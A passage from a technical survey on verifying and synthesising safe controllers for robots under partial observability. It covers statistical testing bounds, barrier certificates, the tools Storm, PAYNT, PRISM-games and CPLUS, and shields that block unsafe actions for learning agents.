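| 200 | 1.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% |

*Physical AI* (2026) gives the figures for 20 and 50 runs as a guide for robot trials, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the figure for three billion. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (2004), Carter and Woolson derive the formula for small medical trials and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients were unharmed.

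Sampling gives much weaker evidence of safety than calculation does. For the two-press controller in the corridor, the equations give a risk of exactly zero. After 200 clean runs, a tester who doesn't know the model can say only that the risk is probably below 1.5%, and no number of runs can establish almost-sure avoidance. Sampling is much better at exposing bad controllers, such as the three-press controller, which has only a 2% chance of getting through three runs without a fall.

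The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the formula to cases where some runs fail. It inverts the exact binomial distribution, so its error rate never exceeds the stated one. One failure in 200 runs raises the upper bound from 1.5% to about 2.4%. The usual textbook interval relies on a normal approximation and has zero width when there are no failures, so even a single clean run would put the risk at exactly zero. Budde and colleagues found that five of the eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs use a method with a valid guarantee, compared with only two of the ten that determine the number of runs themselves. Recomputing the interval after every run and stopping as soon as it is narrow enough is a common mistake that can invalidate even Clopper–Pearson. Estimating an unknown probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes at most 9,701 runs with Clopper–Pearson,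 but 18,445 with the cruder bound that several tools use.

All these figures assume that the runs are independent. For this reason, *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing learned policies, resets the simulator to a fresh random state before each run. *Physical AI* warns that trials on real robots may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. In an extreme case, 200 runs might consist of ten batches, where all the runs within a batch have the same outcome. That gives only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26%.

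Each run must also end, so if runs last 50 steps, the bound covers only those 50 steps. A robot that falls with probability one in 100,000 at each step would survive all 200 runs about 90% of the time, although it is certain to fall eventually. To confirm that a run is safe forever, a tester has to know that the robot has entered a part of the product chain that it can't leave and that contains no bad state. Budde and colleagues explain that a program can detect this statistically, given a lower limit on the transition probabilities, but may then have to store as many states as an exact method would.

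### When there is no chain to solve

Sampling is often the only choice when a simulator outputs next states but not their probabilities, or when the model has too many states to store. It may also be the only choice when the policy is a neural network with real-valued memory, because the product chain can then be infinite.

A network that closely matches a known good policy can still perform badly, so it also has to be tested by running it. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives an example from Frozen Lake, a gridworld with holes in the ice. A network that copies an expert's action in every cell but one has almost perfect accuracy, but it does badly if its one mistake leads into a hole. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes deep statistical model checking, which simulates many runs with the network choosing each action and estimates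 the failure rate from them. Gros and colleagues tested it on a simplified driving task. The method treats the network as a black box but needs an executable model of the environment.

A neural network controller can still be checked by exact calculation if it has no memory and the model is explicit. One can run the network on every state and record its actions in a table. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) builds a Markov chain from such a policy and checks it with the model checker Storm. Under partial observability, one would run the network once per observation, which means 36 times for the small Refuel grid.

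A proof that covers most cases can greatly reduce the sampling needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a program that is proven correct on all inputs except a region of probability w. If the program fails on a fraction r of the inputs in that region, its overall failure probability is w · r. If w is one in a million, a tester who wants an overall bound of one in a billion needs about 3,000 clean runs that all start inside the region, instead of three billion runs without the proof.

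### Barrier certificates over beliefs

A policy that acts on the exact belief may also have no finite product chain, since the robot may never have the same belief twice. Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, bound the risk in such cases without solving the POMDP. They write f(b, a, z) for the belief that follows b after action a and observation z, and they look for a function B(t, b), called a barrier certificate, such that

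- B(0, b₀) < 0
- B(t, f(b, a, z)) ≤ B(t − 1, b) for every belief, action and observation, at every step t up to τ
- B(τ, b) > 0 for every belief b that gives the bad states a total probability above λ.

B starts below zero and never rises, so it is still below zero at step τ. The total belief probability of the bad states at that step is therefore at most λ. This holds for every policy. If bad states are absorbing, the probability of failing by step τ is also at most λ.

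Suppose a robot without sensors slips into a hole with probability at most 0.001 at each step, whatever it does. Let β be the probability that it is in the hole. For any small c above zero,

B(t, b) = β − 0.001t − c

is a valid certificate, because β rises by at most 0.001 per step. Over 50 steps it proves that the risk is at most a hair above 0.05, close to the worst case of 0.0488. Over 2,000 steps the same function gives a bound of 2, which is useless for a probability, while the true worst case is 0.86. A curved function of t and β would do better.

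The requirement covers every possible observation, so it has the same drawback as other bounds that must hold at every belief. If the robot can feel itself fall, no certificate exists for any λ below one unless falling is impossible.

Ahmadi and colleagues also give a version for a single policy. It divides the beliefs into regions according to the action the policy takes, and gives each region its own function. The stated conditions compare each function only with itself, so they do not rule out a jump from one region into an unsafe part of another. A sound version must also require that the new region's function after the jump is no higher than the old region's function before it.

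Finding a certificate is also difficult. The method restricts B to polynomials of a chosen degree and uses convex optimisation to write the required inequalities as sums of squares, which can't be negative. A quadratic in the beliefs of the small Obstacle grid has 741 coefficients, and one for the small Evade grid has about nine million. The examples in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, have only 3 and 16 hidden states. In the 3-state example, polynomials of degree three ruled out a belief that those of degree one did not. A failed search therefore does not show that a policy is unsafe, since a higher degree might succeed.

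Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) point out in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* that Ahmadi and colleagues' method verifies safety but does not produce a controller. Later methods use certificates to correct a robot's actions while it runs, but most of them limit the risk only at each moment, so the total risk can still grow. Vahs and colleagues bound the risk over a finite period using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that ranks the results of sample runs. Their method runs in real time on beliefs with more than 10,000 dimensions. In conformal prediction, a new run has at most a 5% chance of being worse than the worst of 19 earlier ones, provided that all the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. That 5% is an average over the possible sets of 19 runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a particular controller's failure rate is below 5%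 takes 59 runs without a failure.

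## Tools that search for a controller meeting the bound

A program can compute how safe a given controller is in polynomial time, but no program can find a suitable controller in every case. The available tools therefore give partial answers. Some return a controller and its probability of staying safe, which is a lower bound on the best policy's probability. Others return an upper bound on the best policy's probability. A lower bound above the threshold α proves that a suitable policy exists, and an upper bound at or below α proves that none does. If α lies between the two bounds, they don't determine whether a suitable policy exists.

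| Approach | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explore some beliefs and assume a fixed policy beyond them | Storm | Lower bound, with a controller that achieves it |
| Replace each belief by a mix of chosen ones | Storm, PRISM | Upper bound |
| Try controllers with one memory node, then more | PAYNT | Controller with its exact probability |
| Let an opponent choose whatever is hidden | PRISM-games | Lower bound, with a controller that does at least as well |
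| Learn a controller from a planner, then check it | CPLUS | Controller proved to exceed α, or no answer |

### Exploring part of the belief space

Treating each belief as a state turns a POMDP into an ordinary MDP. This "belief MDP" usually has infinitely many states, and the model checker Storm builds only part of it. Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022), in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*, describe the procedure:

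1. Start from the initial belief and use Bayes' rule to compute the next belief for every action and observation.
2. Do the same for the new beliefs, and stop at some limit.
3. At each unexplored belief on the frontier, assume that the robot follows a fixed, simple policy from then on.
4. Solve the resulting finite MDP by standard methods.

The third step takes little computation. If the fixed policy succeeds with probability U(s) from state s, it succeeds with probability Σ b(s) · U(s) from belief b, so the program computes each U(s) once and reuses it for every belief on the frontier. The result is a lower bound because a robot could carry out the plan by following the explored part first and then switching to the fixed policy.

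In a small example from Bork and colleagues, a system becomes ready with probability ½ at each waiting step but gives no sign of it, and acting too early fails. Waiting n steps and then acting succeeds with probability 1 − (½)ⁿ, so deeper exploration moves the bound closer to 1 without reaching it. Their second technique, "belief clipping", removes part of a belief and counts it as failed. After two waiting steps, the system is ready with probability ¾. Clipping removes the other ¼ and continues as if the system were certainly ready, which gives a bound of ¾ without further exploration. Fijalkow and colleagues similarly discard states whose probability falls below a chosen limit. In the POMDPs they study, the set of possible states never grows, so a model with n states needs at most n − 1 cuts along any branch, which limits the total error.

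Giving the robot extra information can't lower its best chance of success, so a model that does this gives an upper bound. Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*, build such a model from a finite set of beliefs, replacing every other belief with a weighted mix of nearby beliefs from the set. Suppose the set contains "certainly in A" and "A or B with equal probability". A belief that gives A a probability of 0.8 is then 0.6 of the first plus 0.4 of the second. Using the mix amounts to telling the robot which of the two applies. If the set contains only beliefs that give one state a probability of 1, the robot learns its exact state, and the model becomes an ordinary MDP.

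The 2020 method was designed for verification. It assumes a policy that tries to reach the bad states, and computes an upper bound on the probability that any policy reaches them. In one nine-state example, the best policy without memory reaches the target with probability 0.58, and a policy that starts with a different action reaches it with probability 0.64. Some policy achieves 0.65, but none achieves 0.7. An upper bound below 0.7 proves that none does, which testing more policies could never do. For a robot that tries to avoid the bad states, the same construction gives an upper bound on its probability of staying safe under any policy.

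Together, the two kinds of bound can settle a case where the best probability of staying safe exactly equals the threshold. In the earlier example, a robot starts in one of two identical-looking rooms, one harmless and one with a floor that eventually gives way. Standing still is safe with probability ½, and a robot that knew its room would do no better, so the best probability is exactly ½. The search over controllers and the horizon bound could not settle this case at a threshold of ½.

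Exploration is particularly weak when the robot only has to avoid bad states. If the robot must reach a goal, some runs get there within the explored part, so the bound is positive even with a useless fixed policy. But if it must stay safe forever, no run has succeeded by the time it reaches the frontier. Unless beliefs start to repeat, every safe run crosses the frontier, so the bound is at most an average of the fixed policy's values there. If that policy is certain to enter a bad state eventually, the bound is zero at any depth.

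In *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026) value a belief in another way. They first find winning supports, from which some policy succeeds almost surely, then value a belief by the probability it assigns to such a support. In the example with two rooms, this immediately certifies ½, because the harmless room is a winning support by itself. The same policy must work from every state in the support. In their example, two states look alike, but one requires an action that is fatal in the other. A planner that rewarded both states because each is winning when fully observed would be too optimistic. Their planner chooses actions online, but it can switch to the verified policy once it reaches a certified belief.

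### Trying controllers of growing memory

PAYNT searches finite-state controllers directly. In *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022) start with single-node controllers and add memory if these aren't good enough. The number of candidates grows too quickly to test each one, so PAYNT evaluates whole families of them at once.

For each family, PAYNT solves an easier problem in which the choice of action may depend on the robot's true state. No controller in the family can do better than the solution to this problem, so if that solution misses the threshold, PAYNT discards the whole family. If the solution makes the same choice in all states that look alike to the robot, PAYNT can use it as a controller. Otherwise, PAYNT picks an observation where the choices conflict, splits the family according to what the controller does there,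 and repeats the process on each part.

PAYNT can also test a single controller and, if it fails, look for a small part of the product chain that is enough to prove the failure. Every controller that makes the same choices in that part must also fail, so PAYNT can discard them all.

Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate the search on a slippery maze where the robot should go right in one cell and left in another that looks the same. No single-node controller can guarantee reaching the goal. PAYNT therefore gives the controller a second node at that observation, and does the same for a second ambiguous observation. The third round finds an optimal controller, which needs 7.17 steps on average. Adding memory only where choices conflict keeps the families of candidate controllers much smaller than adding it everywhere.

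*Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) notes that finding a deterministic controller with a fixed amount of memory is decidable and NP-complete. Given enough time, a complete search can therefore prove that no such controller of a given size works, but a larger one still might. Solving the easier problem, in which the controller sees the full state, gives a limit on what any policy can achieve, though often a loose one. PAYNT's default settings skip some candidates to save time, so a failed search with those settings proves less than a failed complete search.

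The comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues included a four-by-four grid with cells to avoid, a harder variant of it, and a version of Refuel with 208 states. The table also lists the upper bounds that Bork and colleagues reported for the same models in 2022.

| Model | PRISM's interval | Storm: best lower bound | Storm: upper bound | PAYNT: best controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid grid | 0.21 to 1.00 | 0.93 (14 s) | 0.98 | 0.93 (under 1 s) |
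| Harder avoid grid | 0.21 to 1.00 | 0.85 (1,913 s) | 0.99 | 0.93 (580 s) |
| Refuel | 0.67 to 0.72 (4,625 s) | 0.67 (under 1 s) | 0.69 | 0.67 (170 s) |

PRISM's interval on the avoid grids leaves almost every useful threshold undecided, although the model has only 17 states. PAYNT does best on the harder grid. On Refuel, PAYNT's default search stopped at 0.63, and it matched Storm only after a different search over controllers with two full memory nodes. On a large version of Rocks, where lower cost is better, Storm found a policy with an expected cost of 20, while PAYNT's best was 42.

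PAYNT also accepts several requirements at once, such as separate bounds on falling and arriving, because it evaluates each candidate against all of them.

### Replacing hidden information by an opponent

Winterer and colleagues avoid beliefs by turning the POMDP into a game in which all states that give the same observation are merged. The robot chooses an action, and an opponent then chooses which of the merged states the robot was in. Both players see the merged state, so software such as PRISM-games can solve the game with standard methods.

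The solution is a policy for the robot and a probability that it achieves against every opponent. The real environment behaves like one particular opponent, so the policy does at least as well there. The game gives a lower bound, and applying the policy to the original model gives the policy's exact probability. The fully observable MDP gives an upper bound.

Winterer and colleagues tested the method on a robot that crosses a room while a vacuum cleaner moves at random. The robot can see up to three cells away.

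| Room | Bound from the game | Same policy in the original model | Upper bound (full observability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0.9740 | 0.9825 | 0.9882 |
| 6 × 6 | 0.9830 | 0.9933 | 0.9970 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.9914 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| 30 × 30 | 0.9921 | out of memory | 0.9999 |

PRISM's POMDP solver needed 176 seconds for the 5 × 5 room and ran out of memory at 6 × 6. The game approach took half a second for the 5 × 5 room and about eight minutes for the 30 × 30 room. Its policy is also far better than one that ignores the cleaner, which has a safety probability of only 0.82 in the 10 × 10 room.

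Unlike the real cleaner, the opponent may place the cleaner anywhere the robot can't see once it is out of sight. In a corridor four cells wide, the robot can pass the cleaner and then meet it again further on, so the bound falls from 0.92 for a corridor of length 40 to 0.83 for length 100. Winterer and colleagues fix this by letting the robot remember which quarter of the corridor it last saw the cleaner in, which raises the bound to 0.97 at every length. Even the original policy is safe with probability above 0.996 in the real model. The opponent's extra freedom also makes the robot sometimes move towards the cleaner in a two-room map, because the cleaner is less dangerous in the game while the robot can see it.

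The method depends on the robot knowing its own position. In the two-cell example, after a silent reading, the robot assigns a probability of only 0.027 to being in B, next to the hole. The opponent isn't bound by that probability and can put the robot in B every time, so a step to the right has a risk of 0.9 instead of 0.024. If the robot can't tell any safe cell from any other, the opponent can move it next to a hole before every step.

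### Learning a controller from a planner

CPLUS (Counterexample-guided Policy Learning Using Sampling), by Chakraborty and colleagues, combines a planner that chooses good actions but offers no guarantees with a model checker that can confirm whether a controller is safe. It adapts L*, Angluin's algorithm for learning an unknown finite-state machine through queries. For each history queried, the planner DESPOT chooses an action by sampling possible futures and comparing their discounted rewards. The model checker Storm checks each proposed controller.

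CPLUS records the planner's outputs in a table. Each row is a history of observations, each column is a possible continuation, and each entry lists the actions the planner would take along that continuation. Histories with identical rows share a memory node.

The first rounds on the four-by-three map, with a safety threshold of 0.7, go as follows:

1. The planner's first advice is to go right. CPLUS builds a controller with one node that always goes right.
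2. Storm finds that four successful moves to the right take the robot off the map. This path has probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, and the permitted risk is below 0.3, so the one path is enough to refute the controller.
3. CPLUS compares the planner's advice with the controller's actions along this path. They agree on the first three moves, but the planner would go up on the fourth. CPLUS adds a column that covers the next three observations. From the start, the planner's next three actions are right, right and right, while one observation later they are right, right and up. These histories now have different rows and need separate nodes. Filling in the rest of the table in the same way produces four nodes.
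4. The result is the four-node controller described earlier. Storm confirms that it is safe with probability 0.729, so CPLUS returns it.

The guarantee comes entirely from the last check, so it does not depend on the quality of the planner's output. The finished controller also needs only a table lookup at each step, whereas the planner would have to search again before every move.

A failed run is harder to interpret. If the planner chooses the same actions as the controller along every failing path, CPLUS has nothing to correct and stops, even though a better policy may exist that the planner didn't find. If the planner's choices depend on an ever longer history, CPLUS may keep adding nodes forever. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that CPLUS finishes with a correct controller if the planner follows a finite-memory policy that meets the threshold with some margin and the discount is close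 enough to one.

### Why one repeated move was enough on random grids

In 2026, Chakraborty and colleagues compared CPLUS with PAYNT and Storm under a time limit of 600 seconds. One set of tests used their random grids, where a tenth of the cells are holes and all safe cells look alike. They tested five grids of each size, from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20. Moves succeeded with probability 0.9. The robot started in a random safe cell and only had to avoid the holes.

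At a threshold of 0.2, CPLUS and PAYNT solved every grid. The table gives the results at 0.5. The last column shows roughly how safe it is to repeat one move forever, as explained below.

| Grid | Solved by CPLUS | Solved by PAYNT | Storm's bound (beliefs explored) | Estimate for one repeated move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 (17.8 million) | 0.82 |
| 10 × 10 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 (10.5 million) | 0.65 |
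| 15 × 15 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 (5.4 million) | 0.53 |
| 20 × 20 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 (3.2 million) | 0.44 |

PAYNT took about a hundredth of a second or less to find its controllers, all of which had one node. Chakraborty and colleagues do not explain why one node is enough, but the set-up suggests a reason. Every safe cell gives the same observation, so a one-node controller must repeat the same move. If leaving the grid were fatal, as it is on the four-by-three map, the robot would be certain to fall. The edges of the random grids must therefore be harmless, presumably because the robot stays where it is when it hits one.

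A robot that always goes left either falls into a hole or reaches the left edge and stays there. If there are k cells between it and the edge, it avoids holes with probability about 0.9ᵏ. Averaging this over the columns of an N × N grid gives (1 − 0.9ᴺ)/(0.1N), the estimate in the table. PAYNT can pick the best of four directions for each map, so it should do somewhat better than the estimate. Its results fit this, including the single failure on the largest grids, where the estimate drops below 0.5.

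Storm's lower bound of zero is valid, but it would be valid for any model, so it isn't evidence that the grids are dangerous. It results from the weakness described earlier. As the robot keeps moving left, it becomes more certain that it has reached the edge, but its belief never exactly repeats, so even the safest runs cross the frontier. Chakraborty and colleagues explain that Storm had no safe policy to assume beyond the frontier. Moving left would have been a safe policy for many of the beliefs there.

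CPLUS failed to find controllers that PAYNT found almost instantly. One possible cause is the planner's discount, which gives a fall 20 steps ahead only about a third of the weight of an immediate one.

These grids are a poor test of planning with limited sensors. The robot can stay safe by driving into a wall and idling there, so it never has to work out where it is. Adding a goal does not always make the test much harder if the threshold is low. With a threshold of 0.5, PAYNT also solved Refuel and the small Rocks grid with one-node controllers, in less than a tenth of a second each.

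### Problems that need a longer memory

The hallway and card problems gave very different results. In the hallways, a robot must reach a certain cell with probability above 0.99, again without being able to tell most cells apart. In one version, it must go right 50 times and then down. In the card games, somebody secretly removes or duplicates one card in a small deck. The player draws cards at random, returning each one, and must identify the changed card with a single guess. The player has 2N steps for a deck of N cards, and the probability threshold is 0.5.

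| Problem | CPLUS | PAYNT | Storm's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 16 states | 25 nodes, 78 s | 5 nodes, 1.4 s | 1.00 |
| Hallway, 24 states | 20 nodes, 69 s | not solved | 1.00 |
| Right 50 times, then down | 53 nodes, 139 s | not solved | 1.00 |
| Removed card, deck of 5 | 118 nodes, 45 s | not solved | 0.85 |
| Duplicated card, deck of 4 | 356 nodes, 225 s | not solved | 0.56 |
| Duplicated card, deck of 5 | not solved | not solved | 0.51 |

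PAYNT scales poorly because the number of possible controllers grows quickly with memory. With four observations and four moves, there are about 10⁴⁹³ ways to fill in a controller of 53 nodes. Pruning removes many at a time, but not enough to make the search practical. CPLUS avoids searching this space by adding nodes only where the planner's recommended action differs. It needed only two rounds to build a controller that counts to 50.

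Storm succeeded in the hallways partly because its task was easier. Its policies choose moves at random, and with no holes and no deadline, a robot moving this way can eventually reach the goal with probability one. PAYNT looks only for deterministic controllers, which can't move at random. CPLUS solved a harder problem than Storm did because it needs a deadline, which Chakraborty and colleagues set at 100 steps.

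The card games suit Storm because they end, and it needed only 103 beliefs for the game with three cards and 919 for the version with five. With three cards and one removed, the player can draw five times and use the sixth step to guess. Two different cards remain in the deck, and all five draws show the same one with probability 1/16. The player then has to guess between two possibilities, so the overall chance of success is 1 − 1/32, or 0.97, which matches Storm's result. Remembering which cards have appeared is already hard for a small controller, and the duplicated-card game also requires counting how often each one appears.

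Exploration takes much more computation when the number of draws has no fixed limit. In another version of the game, the player can keep drawing but is forced to guess with probability 0.05 at each step. For a duplicated card in a deck of eight, Storm explored 9.2 million beliefs and reached a bound of 0.25. CPLUS found a 68-node controller that beats a threshold of 0.2 in two and a half minutes.

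### Running several tools on the same problem

Chakraborty and colleagues recommend CPLUS as one tool in a portfolio, since no tool did best in every case. PAYNT is a good first choice when a few memory nodes might be enough. Storm works well when runs end or when its fixed policy is already decent, and the game suits robots that see their own position but not everything around them. CPLUS can find larger controllers, but it slows down when there are many different observations because its table needs entries for each. A designer often can't tell in advance which case applies. Running several tools does little to reduce reliability, because a model checker can verify any controller they return in the same way.

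The tools can also use each other's results. When Chakraborty and colleagues replaced DESPOT with a policy computed by Storm, CPLUS solved the five-card removal game in 16 seconds instead of 45. Its controller had 47 nodes, compared with 118 when using DESPOT and the 919 beliefs that Storm explored.

*Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) combines PAYNT and Storm in a tool called SAYNT. SAYNT runs PAYNT for a minute, then gives the best controller found to Storm as the fixed policy beyond the frontier. PAYNT then uses Storm's improved policy to decide which actions to try first and which observations need more memory. In one small example, PAYNT needed 105 model-checking queries to find the best of about 20 billion controllers on its own, and 23 with Storm's policy as a guide.

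They also built a larger problem that is hard for both tools, in which the aim is to reach a target in as few steps as possible. The best policy Storm found within 15 minutes needed 18,870 steps on average, and PAYNT's best needed 8,223. Giving PAYNT's controller to Storm reduced the average to 6,471, and alternating between the tools reached the optimum of 4,805.

The 2026 comparison did not include SAYNT. If it had, PAYNT's one-move controllers would have given Storm a safe policy to assume beyond the frontier on the random grids, and Storm's lower bound would have been at least as high as those controllers' probability of staying safe.

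## Blocking every action that could lead to a bad state

The tools in the previous section produce a complete controller. A designer who already has an agent, perhaps one that is still learning, can instead add a shield, which removes unsafe actions and lets the agent choose among the rest. The strictest shield enforces avoidance or reach-avoid with probability one. It has to track only the belief support, because the support alone determines whether such a specification can be met.

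### How the shield decides what to block

Before the robot moves, software computes a winning region W. This is a set of supports from each of which some policy meets the specification with probability one. While the robot runs, the shield repeats three steps:

1. Update the support after the last action and observation.
2. For each available action, work out the next support for every observation that could follow.
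3. Allow the action only if all of these supports are in W.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) gives an example on a six-by-six grid. A move takes the robot one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. The robot starts in a corner and moves east. Its position sensor is noisy, so it could now be in the second or third cell of the row. Another move east could take it to the fifth cell, which contains an obstacle, so the shield blocks that move. The probability of hitting the obstacle is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if we ignore the sensor reading.

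The shield checks the winning region W, not just the list of bad states, because a state that isn't itself bad, such as the start of a one-way corridor to a hole, may have no safe way out. From every support in W, at least one action is certain to keep the robot in W, so a robot that starts in W always has a permitted action.

The region can contain billions of supports, so Junges and colleagues store only the largest winning ones. This is enough because a policy that works from every state in a set also works from every state in any subset, so every subset of a winning support is also winning. The shield checks whether the new support is a subset of one of the stored supports.

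### Computing the winning region

Junges and colleagues compute the region with a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a list of logical conditions true. They describe an unknown policy without memory using three sets of variables:

- A(z, a) is true if the policy sometimes takes action a when it observes z.
- C(s) is true if the robot may visit state s.
- R(s) is a number, the rank of state s, which must fall along some route to the goal.

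There are four conditions. First, the policy has at least one action for every observation. Second, C is false for every bad state. Third, if the robot may visit s and the policy may take action a there, C is true for every state that a can lead to. Fourth, from every state that the robot may visit before the goal, some action of the policy can lead to a state with a lower rank.

Any solution gives a policy and, for each observation, a winning support made up of the states where C is true. The last condition applies to each state separately. The earlier example of two identical-looking rooms in which one door never opens therefore fails this condition, because no route leads from the second room to the goal.

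Many supports need a policy with memory. Junges and colleagues show how to find these with a small maze, in which cell 10 is the goal and cells 9 and 11 are bad:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | | 7 | | 8 |
| 9 (bad) | | 10 (goal) | | 11 (bad) |

The robot sees only which neighbouring cells are open, so cells 6, 7 and 8 look alike, as do cells 2 and 4. From cell 1 or 5, a policy without memory is enough. The robot moves along the top row, choosing east or west at random in cells 2 and 4, and goes south at 3 and 7. The same policy is fatal from 6 or 8, because it sends the robot south there too.

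After finding this policy, the algorithm adds a "shortcut", an imaginary action that leads straight to the goal from any state where the policy works and to a bad state from anywhere else. The solver can now find a plan for the support {6, 8}, which is to go north and then take the shortcut. In the real maze, taking the shortcut means following the first policy. The algorithm keeps adding shortcuts until the solver finds no new winning supports.

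The resulting shield allows different actions in the same cell depending on what the robot knows about its location. If the robot is certain that it is in cell 7, it may go north or south, but if it could be in 6, 7 or 8, it may only go north.

The table gives the results for the smaller version of each standard grid. The counts are rounded.

| Grid | Belief supports | Winning supports found | Time |
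|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | 350,000 | 350,000 | 19 s |
| Refuel | 560 trillion | 120 billion | 6 s |
| Evade | 110 million | 100 million | 142 s |
| Avoid | 1,100 trillion | 1,100 trillion | 167 s |
| Intercept | 64 billion | 92,000 | 116 s |
| Obstacle | 1.1 billion | 41 million | 2 s |

The algorithm can miss supports that need more memory than the shortcuts provide, but every region it finds along the way is valid. Junges and colleagues also tried a complete method, which applies a model checker to the whole set of supports. It took 400 seconds on Rocks, 219 on Refuel and 6 on Obstacle, and did not finish the other three within 15 minutes. They report that the faster algorithm found the same regions.

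Stopping the search early saves time but makes the shield stricter. On Avoid, the algorithm found a policy for the robot's starting support after 10 seconds, when it had found only 370,000 winning supports. A shield built from those supports alone would be just as safe but would block many harmless moves.

Winning supports can also be used for endless tasks, such as patrolling. Zhou and colleagues define them for goals written in temporal logic, and accept a group of recurring supports only after checking that the task succeeds from every state in those supports.

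### What the designer has to know

The shield needs a list of every transition and observation that can happen, but not their probabilities. Carr and colleagues prove how accurate the list of transitions must be.

| Error in the list | Avoid-only shield | Reach-avoid shield |
|---|---|---|
| It includes a transition that cannot happen | Safe, but may block too much | Safe, but the robot may never reach the goal |
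| It omits a transition that can happen | May allow a fatal action | May allow a fatal action |

Extra transitions do no harm to avoidance because they only make the tracked support larger. The true state is still in it, and the shield still protects the robot from every state in it. (The sentence that introduces this theorem in the paper has the condition the wrong way round, but the formal definition is right.)

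Reaching a goal is different because it depends on a good outcome being possible. Suppose the list includes a jammed door opening as a possible outcome, when in fact the door never opens. A reach-avoid shield may let the robot into a room whose only exit is that door. The robot then avoids the holes but never reaches the goal.

Even with an exact list, a shield can't make the robot head for the goal. The robot is therefore guaranteed to reach the goal only if its policy is also fair, meaning that it keeps trying every permitted action, but the guarantee of avoiding bad states doesn't require a fair policy.

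Junges and colleagues note that most learning agents are fair because they choose partly at random. This is true while they explore, but a trained agent that always takes the action it values most may not be fair. If it isn't, it is still guaranteed to avoid bad states but no longer guaranteed to reach its goal. Even a fair agent may take arbitrarily long to get there.

### Training with and without a shield

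Carr and colleagues ran the founding experiment on shields of this kind for agents that learn with neural networks. They trained agents on the six standard grids using five algorithms (DQN, double DQN, PPO, soft actor-critic and REINFORCE). The shield removed blocked actions from the agent's options before each choice. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps on most grids.

Their main results are for REINFORCE, which plays out a whole episode and then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. It trained for 5,000 episodes on each grid. The table gives the average number of violations per grid, and each episode can contain at most one violation.

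| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent failed in 63 percent of its training episodes. The two zero failure rates follow from the theorem because the shield had the exact list of transitions for the simulated grids, so they mainly confirm that the software works. The theorem does not cover what happens when the shield is removed.

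In the removal experiments, the agent trained with a full shield for 1,000 episodes. When Carr and colleagues suddenly removed the shield, the agent failed in about 47 percent of the remaining 4,000 episodes. It had learned some good habits, but it had never taken a blocked action, so it had never been penalized for one. They also tried removing the shield gradually, by applying it with a probability that fell from one to zero. The agent then made occasional mistakes and learned from them while the shield still prevented most of the others. That remaining protection explains some of the difference during learning, but the five violations after learning suggest that the agent had largely learned to do without the shield. A designer who removes the shield gradually gives up the guarantee, and the agent has to fail a few times to learn.

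The shield also made learning faster on most grids. In Obstacle, an agent that moves at random without a shield crashes after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it can't crash, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps. Early in training, the shielded agent therefore already receives the reward for reaching the exit, whereas the unshielded agent receives almost only penalties. On the Avoid grid, an unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner that the patrols never visit. It loses 1 point per step there, for a total of −100, while the best policy earns 991.

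Unshielded agents also take risky actions when their estimates favour those actions. At one point in Obstacle, a DQN agent valued moving south at 784 and moving west at 733, and south was better from most of the cells it might have been in. It moved south on two consecutive steps and hit a trap with a penalty of 1,000.

Carr and colleagues tested whether a "state estimator", which gives the agent the current support, could replace the shield. It helped the agent learn but did not prevent violations, because the support describes where the robot may be and the agent still has to discover which actions are dangerous there. In one test on Obstacle, they gave an unshielded agent its observation, the support and the list of actions the shield would permit. It still did worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation. The estimator and the shield do work well together. On Obstacle,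 REINFORCE took roughly 2,000 episodes to make good progress with only the shield, but it learned quickly with both.

Carr and colleagues also tried reward shaping, which gives the agent extra reward for getting closer to the target. Agents learned faster over the first 1,000 episodes, but their final performance was sometimes worse. Carr and colleagues suggest that the extra reward encourages unshielded agents to explore dangerously. Shielded agents did better than unshielded ones with or without reward shaping.

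The shield helped little on Evade. An agent moving at random reached the goal in about 1 percent of episodes without the shield and 8 percent with it, so training still provided few rewards to learn from. The shield often blocked nothing, which is consistent with the earlier count that about nine in ten of Evade's supports are winning. When it did block a move, the robot could usually take another that was just as good, or scan the grid to find the pursuer. Even without the shield, agents seldom had the collisions it prevented.

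On Refuel, a shield can even reduce the reward. When the robot might run out of charge before the next station, the shield makes it turn back, so it may need several attempts to get across. With episodes of 13 steps, an unshielded agent that risked running out of charge often arrived, while the shielded one never did. The difference faded as episodes became longer.

### Shields inside a planner

A shield can also restrict an agent that plans instead of learning. Sheng and colleagues combine a shield with POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), which chooses each action by simulating many possible futures. The planner represents its belief as a collection of sampled states called particles.

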